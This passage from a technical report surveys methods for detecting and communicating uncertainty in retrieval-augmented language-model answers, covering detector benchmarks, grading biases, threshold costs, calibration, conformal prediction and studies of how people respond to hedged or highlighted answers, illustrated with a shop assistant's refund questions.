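| SelfCheckGPT with an entailment model | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Semantic entropy predicted from one pass | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Self-assessment | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
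| SAPLMA | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| MIND | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.84 |

Scoring a single answer by its token probabilities worked about as well as SelfCheckGPT with five samples, and better than semantic entropy for every model. Access to a model's internal states helped only with the right classifier. Across all tasks, internal-state methods averaged about the same as token-probability methods, because several internal-state methods did badly.

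Oddly, the shortcut scored 0.74 for Llama-3.1-8B, while the semantic entropy it tries to predict scored 0.51. The classifier may have happened to pick up other signs of error in the hidden states. It did slightly worse than semantic entropy with the other three models, so a team couldn't count on the shortcut doing better.

### What ten samples cost

If a prompt has 1,000 tokens, most of them from the passages, generating a main answer and ten samples takes 11 runs and 11,000 prompt tokens when the software reprocesses the prompt each time. When the passages stay fixed, the software can process the prompt once, store the results and reuse them for every answer. The table counts all the tokens that the generator reads and writes.

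| What the generator writes each time | One answer | Eleven answers, shared prompt | Eleven answers, nothing shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short answer (20 tokens) | 1,020 | 1,220 | 11,220 |
| A long answer (200 tokens) | 1,200 | 3,200 | 13,200 |
| Reasoning and an answer (2,000 tokens) | 3,000 | 23,000 | 33,000 |

For short answers, sharing the prompt across samples cuts the total token count from 11 times that of a single answer to 1.2 times. Token counts somewhat understate the remaining overhead, because a model can process a prompt's tokens in parallel but has to generate an answer's tokens one at a time. The samples can be generated in parallel, so the user may not wait much longer, but they still require extra computation.

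Repeating the search removes most of this saving, because software can reuse a stored prompt only up to the first token that differs, and new passages usually change the prompt near its start. A check like R2C, which changes the search between answers, therefore uses close to the amount in the last column, plus whatever the searches use. Reusing the prompt helps less when a model reasons at length, because most of the computation goes into generating text.

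*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) counts a method with five samples as taking five times the computation of one pass. That is fair when the samples share no computation, but too high for short answers from fixed passages. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata also count full passes, and by their count semantic entropy takes 11 runs of the generator and 45 calls to an entailment model. Their own method needs five runs of its small model. If computation grows with parameters times tokens, those five runs take roughly 1% of the computation Gemma2-9B uses to read the prompt once. The main effort in their method comes earlier, in collecting and grading the training answers.

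### How the grading changes the winner

All these AUROCs depend on which answers the researchers count as right. People can grade a few hundred answers, but larger tests need an automatic rule. Exact match requires the same words as a reference answer. Liu and colleagues accept any answer that contains the reference. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appear in both texts in the same order, then combines the fraction of the answer and the fraction of the reference that this series covers. Researchers often count an answer as right if it scores at least 0.3.

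With "14 days" as the reference, the rules disagree about simple cases:

| Answer | Exact match | Contains reference | ROUGE-L | Actually right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Right | Right | 1.00, right | Yes |
| Two weeks | Wrong | Wrong | 0, wrong | Yes |
| 30 days | Wrong | Wrong | 0.50, right | No |
| You have 14 days from delivery to return the item for a full refund | Wrong | Right | 0.25, wrong | Yes |

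*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared ROUGE-L with grades from GPT-4o mini, using Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on questions without passages. The table shows the AUROCs for Mistral on NQ-Open. Effective rank and Eigenscore both measure how varied the model's hidden states are.

| Detector | Graded by ROUGE-L | Graded by GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
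| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Semantic entropy moves from last to first among these four, although the answers and detectors stay the same. The paper gives perplexity's drop as 45.9%, but it divides the drop by the final value. Relative to the starting value, the drop is 31%.

Three annotators graded 200 of Mistral's answers and agreed more with the judge model, GPT-4o mini, than with ROUGE-L. They found that 60% of the answers ROUGE-L marked wrong were right, compared with 26% of those GPT-4o mini marked wrong. The researchers chose the sample to include many cases where ROUGE-L and GPT-4o mini disagreed, so neither rate applies to ordinary answers. GPT-4o mini's labels still contain a lot of noise in these hard cases.

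The studies also treat refusals differently. *The Illusion of Progress* counts them as errors, while Li and colleagues exclude them. Ten identical refusals have zero semantic entropy, so they would lower the method's score if counted as errors and have no effect if excluded.

### Answer length as a hidden cue

With a two-word reference, ROUGE-L falls below 0.3 once an answer reaches 12 words, even if it contains the reference exactly. A detector that gives long answers lower confidence will therefore score well under this grading, even if it can't detect errors. *The Illusion of Progress* reports correlations with answer length of 0.76 to 0.89 for effective rank and Eigenscore, and 0.44 to 0.63 for semantic entropy. That fits the table, where effective rank and Eigenscore each lost about twice as much as semantic entropy when the grader changed. Perplexity lost even more, although its correlation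 with length was weaker for Mistral, so length can't be the whole explanation. Accepting any answer that contains the reference could create the opposite bias, since longer answers have more chances to include it.

Wrong answers were also longer on average when GPT-4o mini did the grading, so the link between length and error isn't only an artefact. Perhaps a model that starts with a mistake goes on to elaborate it. When the prompt included a few examples, the average length of the sampled answers alone had an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy. The paper's claim that length can match or beat sophisticated detectors is true of several, but semantic entropy had the higher average for both models. For Mistral, though, using ten samples and an entailment model improved AUROC by only 0.02 over length alone, so any test of a new detector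 should include length as a baseline.

### When the test gives away the answer

Some benchmarks make detection easy more directly, by putting both a correct and a false answer in the prompt. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026), which tested 22 methods, found this in four of its six datasets. On one of the four, HaluEval, a simple comparison of the wording reached an AUROC of 0.98 without access to the model. A hidden-state classifier with a similar score on such data may have learned how false answers are phrased.

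The other two datasets, RAGTruth and HaluBench, don't have this flaw. On HaluBench, trained hidden-state classifiers still reached about 0.91, while methods without graded answers did little better than guessing. On RAGTruth, all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57, including SAPLMA, which had scored 0.70 to 0.78 in Li and colleagues' test.

The two results may differ because of which models wrote the answers. RAGTruth's human labels belong to responses from six older models. If Hussain and Kantarcioglu used those labels, their Llama-3.3-70B was reading other models' answers, and its hidden states might not reflect the uncertainty of the models that wrote those answers. Li and colleagues had each model write its own answers, but their labels came from GPT-4o mini, so their higher scores could partly reflect errors that are easy for a model to detect. A shop choosing a detector would learn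 more from testing it on a few hundred of its own assistant's answers, graded by people, than from either figure.

### Trained detectors on new subjects

Li and colleagues trained and tested each classifier on separate parts of the same dataset, so their figures don't measure how well the classifiers work on questions from other datasets. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata trained a passage predictor for Gemma2-9B on SQuAD and used it on other datasets.

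| Test dataset | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on SQuAD | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| TriviaQA | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| WebQuestions | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| PopQA | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The predictor lost most of its advantage over semantic entropy. On unfamiliar questions, it seemed to rely on how closely a passage resembled the question, which the retriever had already roughly measured. This reliance on similarity may also explain why a SQuAD-trained predictor did so well on RefuNQ's invented names. It would be little help to the shop, because the old and current policy pages resemble the refund question equally.

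Training on a mixture of five datasets kept most of the accuracy on all of them. Changing the generator had even less effect. A predictor trained on Gemma2-9B's answers had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.87 for Gemma2-27B, almost the same as one trained on Gemma2-27B's own answers.

Binz, Soudani and Hasibi (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation*, found a different pattern with questions about images. Their detector takes one answer and recalculates its token probabilities without the image, without the retrieved text, and without either. A small trained model turns these three sets of probabilities and the original set into a score. The detector had an average AUROC of 0.88 when the training and test conditions matched, and it kept most of its advantage over other methods when the retriever or dataset changed. Results were mixed when the generator changed,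 perhaps because token probabilities vary more between models than the usefulness of a passage does.

### The models nobody has compared

Tests of these signals with retrieved text mostly use open models of 3 to 27 billion parameters. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested models of up to 72 billion parameters and included two DeepSeek-R1 reasoning models, but they ran only three of their 22 methods on the reasoning models and did not test those models on RAGTruth. None of these comparisons covers the strongest closed models of late 2026 answering from retrieved passages.

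The evidence on frontier models comes from other tasks. In Pawar and colleagues' tests of GPT-5.4, token probabilities did better than standard semantic entropy. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six frontier models had to pick out a teenager's writing and state their confidence. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or tended to be higher when the model was wrong. Average confidence also differed reliably between models, so 90% from one model is a poor guide to what 90% means from another. Guessing an author's age is an unusual task, however, and the models might judge their own accuracy better when answering factual questions from a supplied document.

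Only a provider can run an internal-state classifier on a closed model, but outsiders could test passage utility because training the predictor requires only the model's answers. WebQuestions has 2,474 training questions, so using five passages for each would require about 12,400 short answers. Training on a cheaper model's answers would cost less, and the transfer between the two Gemma models is encouraging. But a much stronger generator may already know many of the answers, and a predictor trained on a weaker model would then flag questions that the stronger one gets right from memory.

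## When should a score lead to an answer, a warning or a refusal?

A score that ranks answers well still needs a threshold, the point at which the assistant adds a warning or refuses to answer. To choose one, the shop can collect questions that weren't used to build or tune the assistant, have people grade its answers, and test different thresholds on the graded answers.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 graded answers are wrong. At one threshold, the detector flags 70% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones.

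| | Wrong | Right | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 180 | 250 | 28% |
| Not flagged | 30 | 720 | 750 | 4% |
| All answers | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |

If the shop withholds the flagged answers, the error rate among the answers customers see falls from 10% to 4%, but the shop also withholds right answers from 180 customers. Most of the flagged answers are right because the assistant gives nine right answers for every wrong one.

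The same detector gives very different results when the share of wrong answers changes. If 2% of answers are wrong, about 7% of the flagged answers and 0.8% of the rest are wrong. If 40% of answers are wrong, those figures rise to 70% and 20%. When most answers are wrong, it can be hard to do better than refusing every question, as R2C's results on MuSiQue showed.

### How costs move the threshold

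A stricter threshold catches more errors but causes more needless warnings. The table compares the threshold above with a looser and a stricter one. A needless warning has a penalty of 1 unit, and a missed error has a penalty of 2, 10 or 30.

| Threshold | Missed errors | Needless warnings | Total cost, missed error = 2 | Total cost, missed error = 10 | Total cost, missed error = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
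| Loose (flags 40% of wrong and 5% of right answers) | 60 | 45 | 165 | 645 | 1,845 |
| Middle (70% and 20%) | 30 | 180 | 240 | 480 | 1,080 |
| Strict (90% and 50%) | 10 | 450 | 470 | 550 | 750 |

The loose threshold gives the lowest total penalty if the penalty for a missed error is 2, the middle one if it is 10, and the strict one if it is 30. A shop answering questions about gift wrapping and a pharmacy answering questions about doses could therefore use the same detector with very different thresholds.

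If the score is a well-calibrated probability, the threshold follows directly from the costs. Let p be the chance that the answer is wrong, M the cost of a missed error and W the cost of a needless warning. A warning is worthwhile when

p × M > (1 − p) × W, or p > W / (M + W)

With M = 10 and W = 1, the assistant should warn whenever the chance of an error is above 1/11, or about 9%. With M = 2, the threshold rises to 33%. These thresholds apply only if a warning prevents all the harm from a wrong answer, which depends on how readers react to the warning.

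### Aiming for a fixed error rate

Some organizations would rather set a maximum error rate than assign a penalty to errors. Phillips and colleagues describe the usual rule, which is to choose the most permissive threshold that keeps the error rate among the answers shown at or below that maximum on a set of graded questions.

That rule can fail by chance. If the shop's threshold lets through 200 graded answers and 8 are wrong, the measured error rate is 4%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 8%. Trying many thresholds and keeping the most permissive one that passes also favours lucky results. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a score's ability to rank errors doesn't guarantee the error rate of the selected answers. The shop should check its chosen threshold on a second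 batch of graded questions.

More grading can't solve the problem of unanimous errors. If 5% of the answers with ten matching samples are wrong, no threshold on agreement can bring the error rate below 5%, short of refusing everything. Phillips and colleagues found such a floor with Ministral-8B on biomedical questions. Using entropy-based scores, the system couldn't get its error rate down to 15% without declining nearly every question, and when the researchers set strict targets, the actual rate stayed well above them. Adding a classifier trained on graded answers lowered the floor.

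### Why a threshold goes out of date

A threshold works only while new questions and answers resemble the graded ones used to set it. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) tested thresholds when they differ. They used 500 graded questions to set thresholds that should catch a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured the share caught on 1,000 other questions. The table shows the average gap between the target share and the actual share, in percentage points, for Llama-3-8B answering TriviaQA questions without documents.

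| Score | Threshold set on TriviaQA | Set on Natural Questions | Set on school maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 3.5 | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| Eigenvalue score | 4.2 | 3.5 | 19.1 |
| Self-assessment | 3.5 | 8.7 | 25.5 |
| Stated confidence | 17.2 | 18.2 | 28.0 |

With a gap of 19 points, a team that aims to catch 70% of errors might catch only 51%, or catch 89% and issue far more needless warnings than it planned. Semantic entropy was the most robust of these four scores. But even if the share of errors caught stays the same, customers will see a higher error rate when the assistant makes more mistakes.

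Any of three changes could make the shop's threshold unreliable. When the shop cuts the refund period to 14 days but leaves the old page online, the assistant starts making new errors, many of them with full agreement among its answers. A new generator may repeat its mistakes more consistently than the old one. New customers may ask different questions, such as ones about returning gifts.

Bakman and colleagues found that typos and earlier chat messages hardly affected most scores. An instruction to answer confidently weakened them, especially token-probability scores with GPT-4o-mini, but scores based on agreement among answers were less affected. A team that rewrites its system prompt should therefore recheck its threshold. Its regular checks should also include answers the detector did not flag, since those contain the errors it missed.

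### Turning agreement into a probability

If eight of ten samples match, the generator would probably give that answer about 80% of the time. This estimate is rough because, with only ten samples, the long-run share could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 94%. Agreement measures how often the model repeats an answer, which may differ from how often the answer is right.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested when the share of the most common answer matches the chance that it is right. They drew 50 answers per question at temperature 1 from models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia and maths questions without documents. The two figures were close for base models, which have had only their initial training on text, as long as the models answered without reasoning first.

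The researchers' explanation is that training rewards a base model for giving high probability to the text that actually comes next. If a model gave its most likely answers a 70% probability but only 60% of them were right, it could improve by making those answers less likely, so training should remove the mismatch. But the model can only make this correction if it can predict its likely answers before it starts writing, which it usually can't do when it has to work through a maths problem first.

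Instruction-tuned models were often overconfident, so eight matching samples out of ten could mean that the answer had a chance well below 80% of being right. Reasoning could make models underconfident instead. When base models reasoned through school maths problems, the most common answer was almost always right even though many samples disagreed with it, so eight matching samples could mean a chance of nearly 100%. Neither result comes from tests with retrieved passages, and a model can't learn from its general training how many of the shop's pages are out of date.

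The shop can instead work out the conversion from its own graded answers. Suppose it has 500, with ten samples each.

| Samples matching the main answer | Graded answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 276 | 92% |
| 9 | 80 | 64 | 80% |
| 8 | 50 | 31 | 62% |
| 7 | 30 | 19 | 63% |
| 6 or fewer | 40 | 14 | 35% |

Answers with seven matches did slightly better than those with eight, presumably by chance. Isotonic regression, a common conversion method, merges neighbouring groups that are out of order. Here it gives both groups 50/80, so eight of ten means a 62.5% chance of being right. Another method, Platt scaling, fits a smooth curve,

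P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b))

where s is the share of matching samples and a and b are numbers chosen to fit the graded answers. Isotonic regression can follow irregular patterns that this curve would miss. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), a study of maths questions, it often reduced calibration error more.

Neither conversion can distinguish between answers with the same score, so a unanimous "30 days" from the old page would get 92%, like every other unanimous answer in the shop's table.

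Such a conversion typically needs graded answers to the kind of questions the system will face (*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, 2026). Some methods do tolerate moderate changes in the questions. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calibrated scores on one group of languages and tested them on another. The average calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities.

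### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers instead of a probability for one answer. The set should contain the right answer at least a chosen share of the time. For a multiple-choice question, the method works as follows:

1. Choose an acceptable miss rate, α. With α = 0.1, the set should contain the right answer at least 90% of the time.
2. For each of n graded questions, calculate how badly the right answer fits the model's prediction. The simplest score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer.
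3. Sort these scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 questions, this is the 90th. Call it q.
4. For a new question, calculate the same kind of score for every option and keep all options with a score of at most q.

If q is 0.75, the set includes every option with a probability of at least 0.25. If the model assigns a probability of 0.60 to 14 days, 0.30 to 30 days and 0.10 to 28 days, the set is {14 days, 30 days}. If it assigns 0.90 to 14 days, the set contains only that answer, and the smaller set indicates less uncertainty.

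The guarantee assumes that the new question is like another random draw from the source of the graded questions. The score of its right answer is then equally likely to take any of the 100 positions among the 99 earlier scores. It has at least a 90% chance of being in the first 90, in which case the set contains the right answer. The guarantee holds even if the model is poorly calibrated.

This guarantee covers only the average over all questions. If 900 of 1,000 questions are about delivery and 100 are about refunds, sets that contain the right answer for 95% of the delivery questions and 45% of the refund questions still reach 90% overall. *Filtering with Confidence* (2025) notes that an exact guarantee for every kind of question requires either further assumptions or sets too large to be useful. Single-answer sets can also be right less than 90% of the time. If half of the sets contain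 every option, they always include the right answer, so the other half could contain one answer each and be right only 80% of the time.

The guarantee also no longer holds when new questions differ from the graded ones, as they would after a policy change. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies the idea to sets of evidence and warns that such a shift requires recalibration. It also warns that the method's premise does not hold when retrieval fails.

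### What the URAG benchmark found

Nguyen and colleagues had to give the model a fixed list of answers in their URAG benchmark to use conformal prediction. For datasets with open questions, they used Gemini to write plausible wrong answers to go with the correct one. Other datasets already had options, such as whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't settle it. They used about half of each dataset to set q, with α = 0.1, and tested eight RAG methods on the rest. The table compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without retrieval and with basic RAG.

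| Dataset | Accuracy without, then with retrieval | Average set size without, then with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| LCA (descriptions of code changes) | 21%, then 76% | 4.64, then 2.46 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 45%, then 70% | 2.59, then 1.94 |
| HealthVer (health claims) | 45%, then 54% | 2.62, then 2.65 |
| ODEX (short coding tasks) | 88%, then 86% | 1.66, then 1.69 |

More accurate methods generally produced smaller sets, with a correlation of −0.76. But on HealthVer, retrieval raised accuracy without making the sets smaller, and they kept an average of 2.65 of the three options. The sets from FiD, an older method, always contained the right answer on this dataset because they always kept all three options. Across all methods and datasets, the sets contained the right answer 86% to 100% of the time. Small shortfalls from 90% are expected because some test sets had fewer than 200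 questions.

URAG's multiple-choice format makes the task easier than a real assistant's because the right answer is always on the list. The shop assistant's ten samples could all be wrong.

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) stud 
ied a version for longer answers that splits an answer into claims, scores each one and removes those below a threshold. The researchers set the threshold using graded answers so that, with a chosen probability, every remaining claim is true. In the reply about returning headphones, such a filter might keep the 14-day limit and remove the false promise of free postage.

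A system with a strict threshold can meet its target by deleting every claim, because an answer with no claims counts as free of errors. Chen and colleagues found that strict targets often produced empty or uninformative answers. The guarantee failed when the test questions differed from the graded ones or when the researchers added distracting material. The researchers had supplied reference texts that were supposed to contain the answer, so poor retrieval would be an additional problem.

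### When the passages don't settle the question

The assistant should be more cautious when its passages don't answer the question, but models often become more willing to answer when given any passages. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines passages as sufficient if they contain enough information for a definite, plausible answer, even if that answer is false. The shop's old policy page is therefore sufficient by itself, but the old and new pages together are insufficient unless something shows which one is current.

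Before the generator writes anything, a language model can check whether the retrieved passages contain enough information to answer the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched human judgments on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases. Joren and colleagues then used it to sort questions from three datasets and compare how models behaved. Without passages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions and Gemini 1.5 Pro declined all of them. With passages, they declined 52% and 18.6% respectively. Some of this fall is desirable, because the passages did answer many questions. But *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) reports that the smaller Gemma model answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without passages and 66.1% with insufficient ones.

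Refusing whenever the passages are insufficient would withhold many correct answers, at least for general knowledge. The strongest models in the study still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. Some of these answers came from training, some from filling a gap in the passages, and some from a correct guess between two options.

Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency check with the model's own estimate of whether its answer was right. They trained a logistic regression, a formula that weights the two signals, to predict wrong answers, and withheld the answer when the predicted risk was too high. On HotpotQA, this raised accuracy among the answered questions by more than 10% for Gemma 27B at the strictest thresholds, and by more than 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it answered about 70% of the questions. The method didn't help Gemma on MuSiQue, which it answered correctly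 only 18.4% of the time and where the sufficiency check received no weight in the formula.

The researchers also tried training models to say "I don't know". The trained models often gave more correct answers but still answered wrongly more often than they declined. A team can also change a separate threshold without retraining the generator.

### Searching again, asking or handing over

A refusal is often not the most useful response to low confidence. The best alternative depends on why confidence is low.

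| Problem | Example in the shop | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The passages lack a necessary fact | A page says that headphones follow "the standard refund period" but doesn't give it | Search for the standard period |
| The question has several readings | "How long does it take?" could mean delivery or a refund | Ask the customer which one they mean |
| The documents conflict | Two pages give different refund periods, and neither has a date | Pass the question to an employee |

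Repeated answers can help identify the second problem. If some samples give a delivery time and others a refund time, the assistant can ask the customer which one they meant. Asking won't resolve the conflict between the policy pages, because the customer doesn't know which page is current.

*Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google product that searches again when information is missing. One component reads the question, the passages and a draft answer, and identifies any missing information. Another writes a new search for it, and the process repeats until the passages are sufficient. For a question about a patient's medicines, diet and allergic reactions, the first search might find nothing about allergies, so the next would look for terms such as "rashes".

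The system answered 90.1% of 824 multi-step questions correctly, even though it had to choose among four document collections. Google reports accuracy gains of up to 34% over standard RAG on factual datasets. The product also plans searches and rewrites queries, so the sufficiency check may account for only part of that gain. The check can't help with the old refund page, because that page looks sufficient.

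When employees check the doubtful answers, their time limits how many the system can flag. In the example at the start of this section, they would have to read 250 answers to find 70 errors, or three to four answers per error. If they had time for only 100, the shop would need a looser threshold, even if a stricter one would cost less.

### Searching only when the model is uncertain

A system can also measure uncertainty before its first search. It answers from memory, and searches only if the score suggests that this answer is unreliable. *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) compared 35 ways of making this decision with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 500 questions from each of six datasets. The table shows one of them, which measures how similar several sampled answers are in wording. A small classifier, trained on each dataset, used the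 similarity score to decide whether to search. An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer.

| Dataset | Correct, never searching | Correct, always searching | Correct, searching when uncertain | Searches per question when uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.6% | 61.0% | 64.6% | 0.22 |
| Natural Questions | 44.6% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 0.58 |
| SQuAD | 17.6% | 31.2% | 31.8% | 0.96 |
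| HotpotQA | 28.6% | 41.0% | 41.0% | 0.95 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 31.8% | 37.4% | 37.6% | 0.97 |
| MuSiQue | 10.6% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 1.00 |

The method avoided 78% of searches on TriviaQA, where always searching slightly reduced accuracy, and 42% on Natural Questions. It searched for nearly every question on the other four datasets. Repeated searching could help more with questions that combine several facts. A method that kept searching as it reasoned scored 45.4% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, with an average of 4.4 searches.

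Skipping a search doesn't necessarily save computation. Moskvoretskii and colleagues count 1.2 model calls per question on TriviaQA, which includes the first answer and the occasional second answer after a search, but evidently not the extra samples. When they trained the decision rule on one dataset and used it on another, accuracy usually fell by less than 4%, but the rule became worse at predicting when the model could answer without a search and tended to trigger more searches.

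In *To Retrieve or Not to Retrieve?*, Dhole (2025) had a system decide before each sentence of a longer answer whether to search. Using a score based on agreement among samples reduced the average number of searches from 4.6 to 2.2, while the F1 score, which here measures word overlap with the reference, fell from 0.58 to 0.56. The test used only 75 questions and an older GPT-3 model. Dhole notes that always searching may be preferable when searches use few resources, since the check requires several runs of the generator.

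The shop has little reason to let its assistant skip the search, which covers only a small set of help pages. If the assistant could skip it whenever its answers from memory matched, ten answers of "30 days" would stop it from looking up the current policy.

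## How do people respond when a system shows its confidence?

Once the shop has chosen a threshold, it has to decide what customers see when an answer fails it. Each way of showing doubt gives customers different information, and customers can misread any of them.

| Form | Example | What it tells the customer | What it can wrongly suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "14 days (80% certain)" | How often answers with this score are right, if the score is calibrated | That someone worked out the odds for this particular question |
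| Label | "Low confidence" | The score fell below a threshold | That answers without the label are safe |
| Hedged wording | "I'm not sure, but it seems to be 14 days" | Much the same as a label | That the hedge is just politeness |
| Highlighted claims | Orange behind "the shop pays the postage" | Which part of the answer is doubtful | That someone has checked the rest |
| Several answers | "14 days" next to "30 days" | The system doesn't always give the same answer | That both are equally likely, or that matching answers confirm each other |
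| Citation | A link to a policy page | Where to check | That the page supports the claim and is up to date |
| Refusal | "I couldn't find the refund period" | No answer was good enough to show | That the help pages don't give one |

A system that refuses to answer when its confidence is low can withhold many right answers, even when the confidence signal is well calibrated. In an example from *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), the model has to discard more than half of its valid answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. Showing a warning instead keeps those answers available, but it only helps if people use the warning well.

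### Trust, reliance and accuracy

Experiments on confidence displays measure trust, reliance and accuracy. Trust is how credible people say an answer or a system is. Reliance is whether they accept an answer, which is good if the answer is right and bad if it is wrong. Accuracy is how often people's own final answers are right.

A useful confidence signal has to reduce reliance on wrong answers more than on right ones, not just lower trust overall. Suppose the shop's assistant gives 90 right answers out of 100, and a permanent warning makes customers ignore a fifth of its answers at random. On average, they avoid two wrong answers but lose 18 right ones. Customers who reject a wrong answer also need another way to find the right one.

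### How well can readers spot errors unaided?

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was right. The participants saw the model's explanation but not its confidence score. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The models' confidence scores, based on token probabilities, had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with only 0.59 to 0.60 for the participants' estimates. The explanations therefore conveyed little of the information in the scores.

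In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied in length. Readers' confidence closely followed the certainty of the wording. It also rose with length, although longer explanations didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the answer and the expression of certainty.

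To estimate the effect of wording that reflects the model's confidence, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the two happened to match. In these, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But participants also chose their own answers to the exam questions, and those answers were no more accurate. Most participants didn't know the subject, so they could recognize a doubtful answer but not correct it. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

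### Hedged wording

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could check any source they liked. Three of the four groups also saw eight AI answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, of which four were right and four wrong. In two of those groups, a randomly chosen half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

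| Group | Final answer matched the AI's | Desire to use the system (1 to 5) | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 3.25 | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 2.91 | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 3.36 | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | – | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced people's agreement with the system and raised their accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects on both, and these were not statistically significant. Ratings of the system's trustworthiness hardly differed between the groups, so measuring only those ratings would have missed the gain in accuracy.

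The people without AI did best, probably because about 93% of them searched the internet, compared with 19% of those who saw AI answers without hedges. The AI was also wrong half the time. The next table shows how often people's final answers were right when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI, in the group without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% |
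| Unhedged answer, first-person group | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| Hedged answer, first-person group | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Unhedged answer, impersonal group | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Hedged answer, impersonal group | 83.1% | 48.0% |

A first-person hedge lowered the share of correct final answers by 3.0 percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong, so it increases the number of correct final answers only if more than about 26% of the hedged answers are wrong. For impersonal hedges, the break-even point is about 43%. In the shop's threshold example, 28% of the flagged answers were wrong, so even a first-person hedge would barely raise the number of customers who end up with a correct answer. It could still be worthwhile if being misled harms a customer much more than an unnecessary check does. These break-even points are rough because they come from an exploratory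 analysis of eight questions.

The choice of phrase matters a great deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer in a simulated trivia task, depending on the words that introduced it:

| Phrase | People relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
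| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

"Pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could both stand for the same score, but people's reliance on them differed by 16 points. People also treated the neutral "I would answer" as fairly confident. "I'm not sure" had a far stronger effect than in Kim and colleagues' experiment, where people still agreed with 73% of the answers that had a first-person hedge. Those answers came with supporting text and links, which may have outweighed the hedge.

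None of these experiments tested showing confidence as a percentage. According to Kim and colleagues' review of earlier research, even experts often misread numerical uncertainty, and people tend to find words more intuitive. But Kim and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people judged sentiment and answered questions better when they saw the system's confidence as a number. The shop would have to test both words and percentages on its own customers.

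### Highlighted text

A highlight can show which claim in a longer answer is doubtful. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) tested such highlights as part of an experiment with 4,927 people representative of US adults. Participants read text from Google's AI Overviews on nine topics, including gun control, inflation and vaccine schedules. Some saw low-certainty passages in orange, and others also saw high-certainty passages in green.

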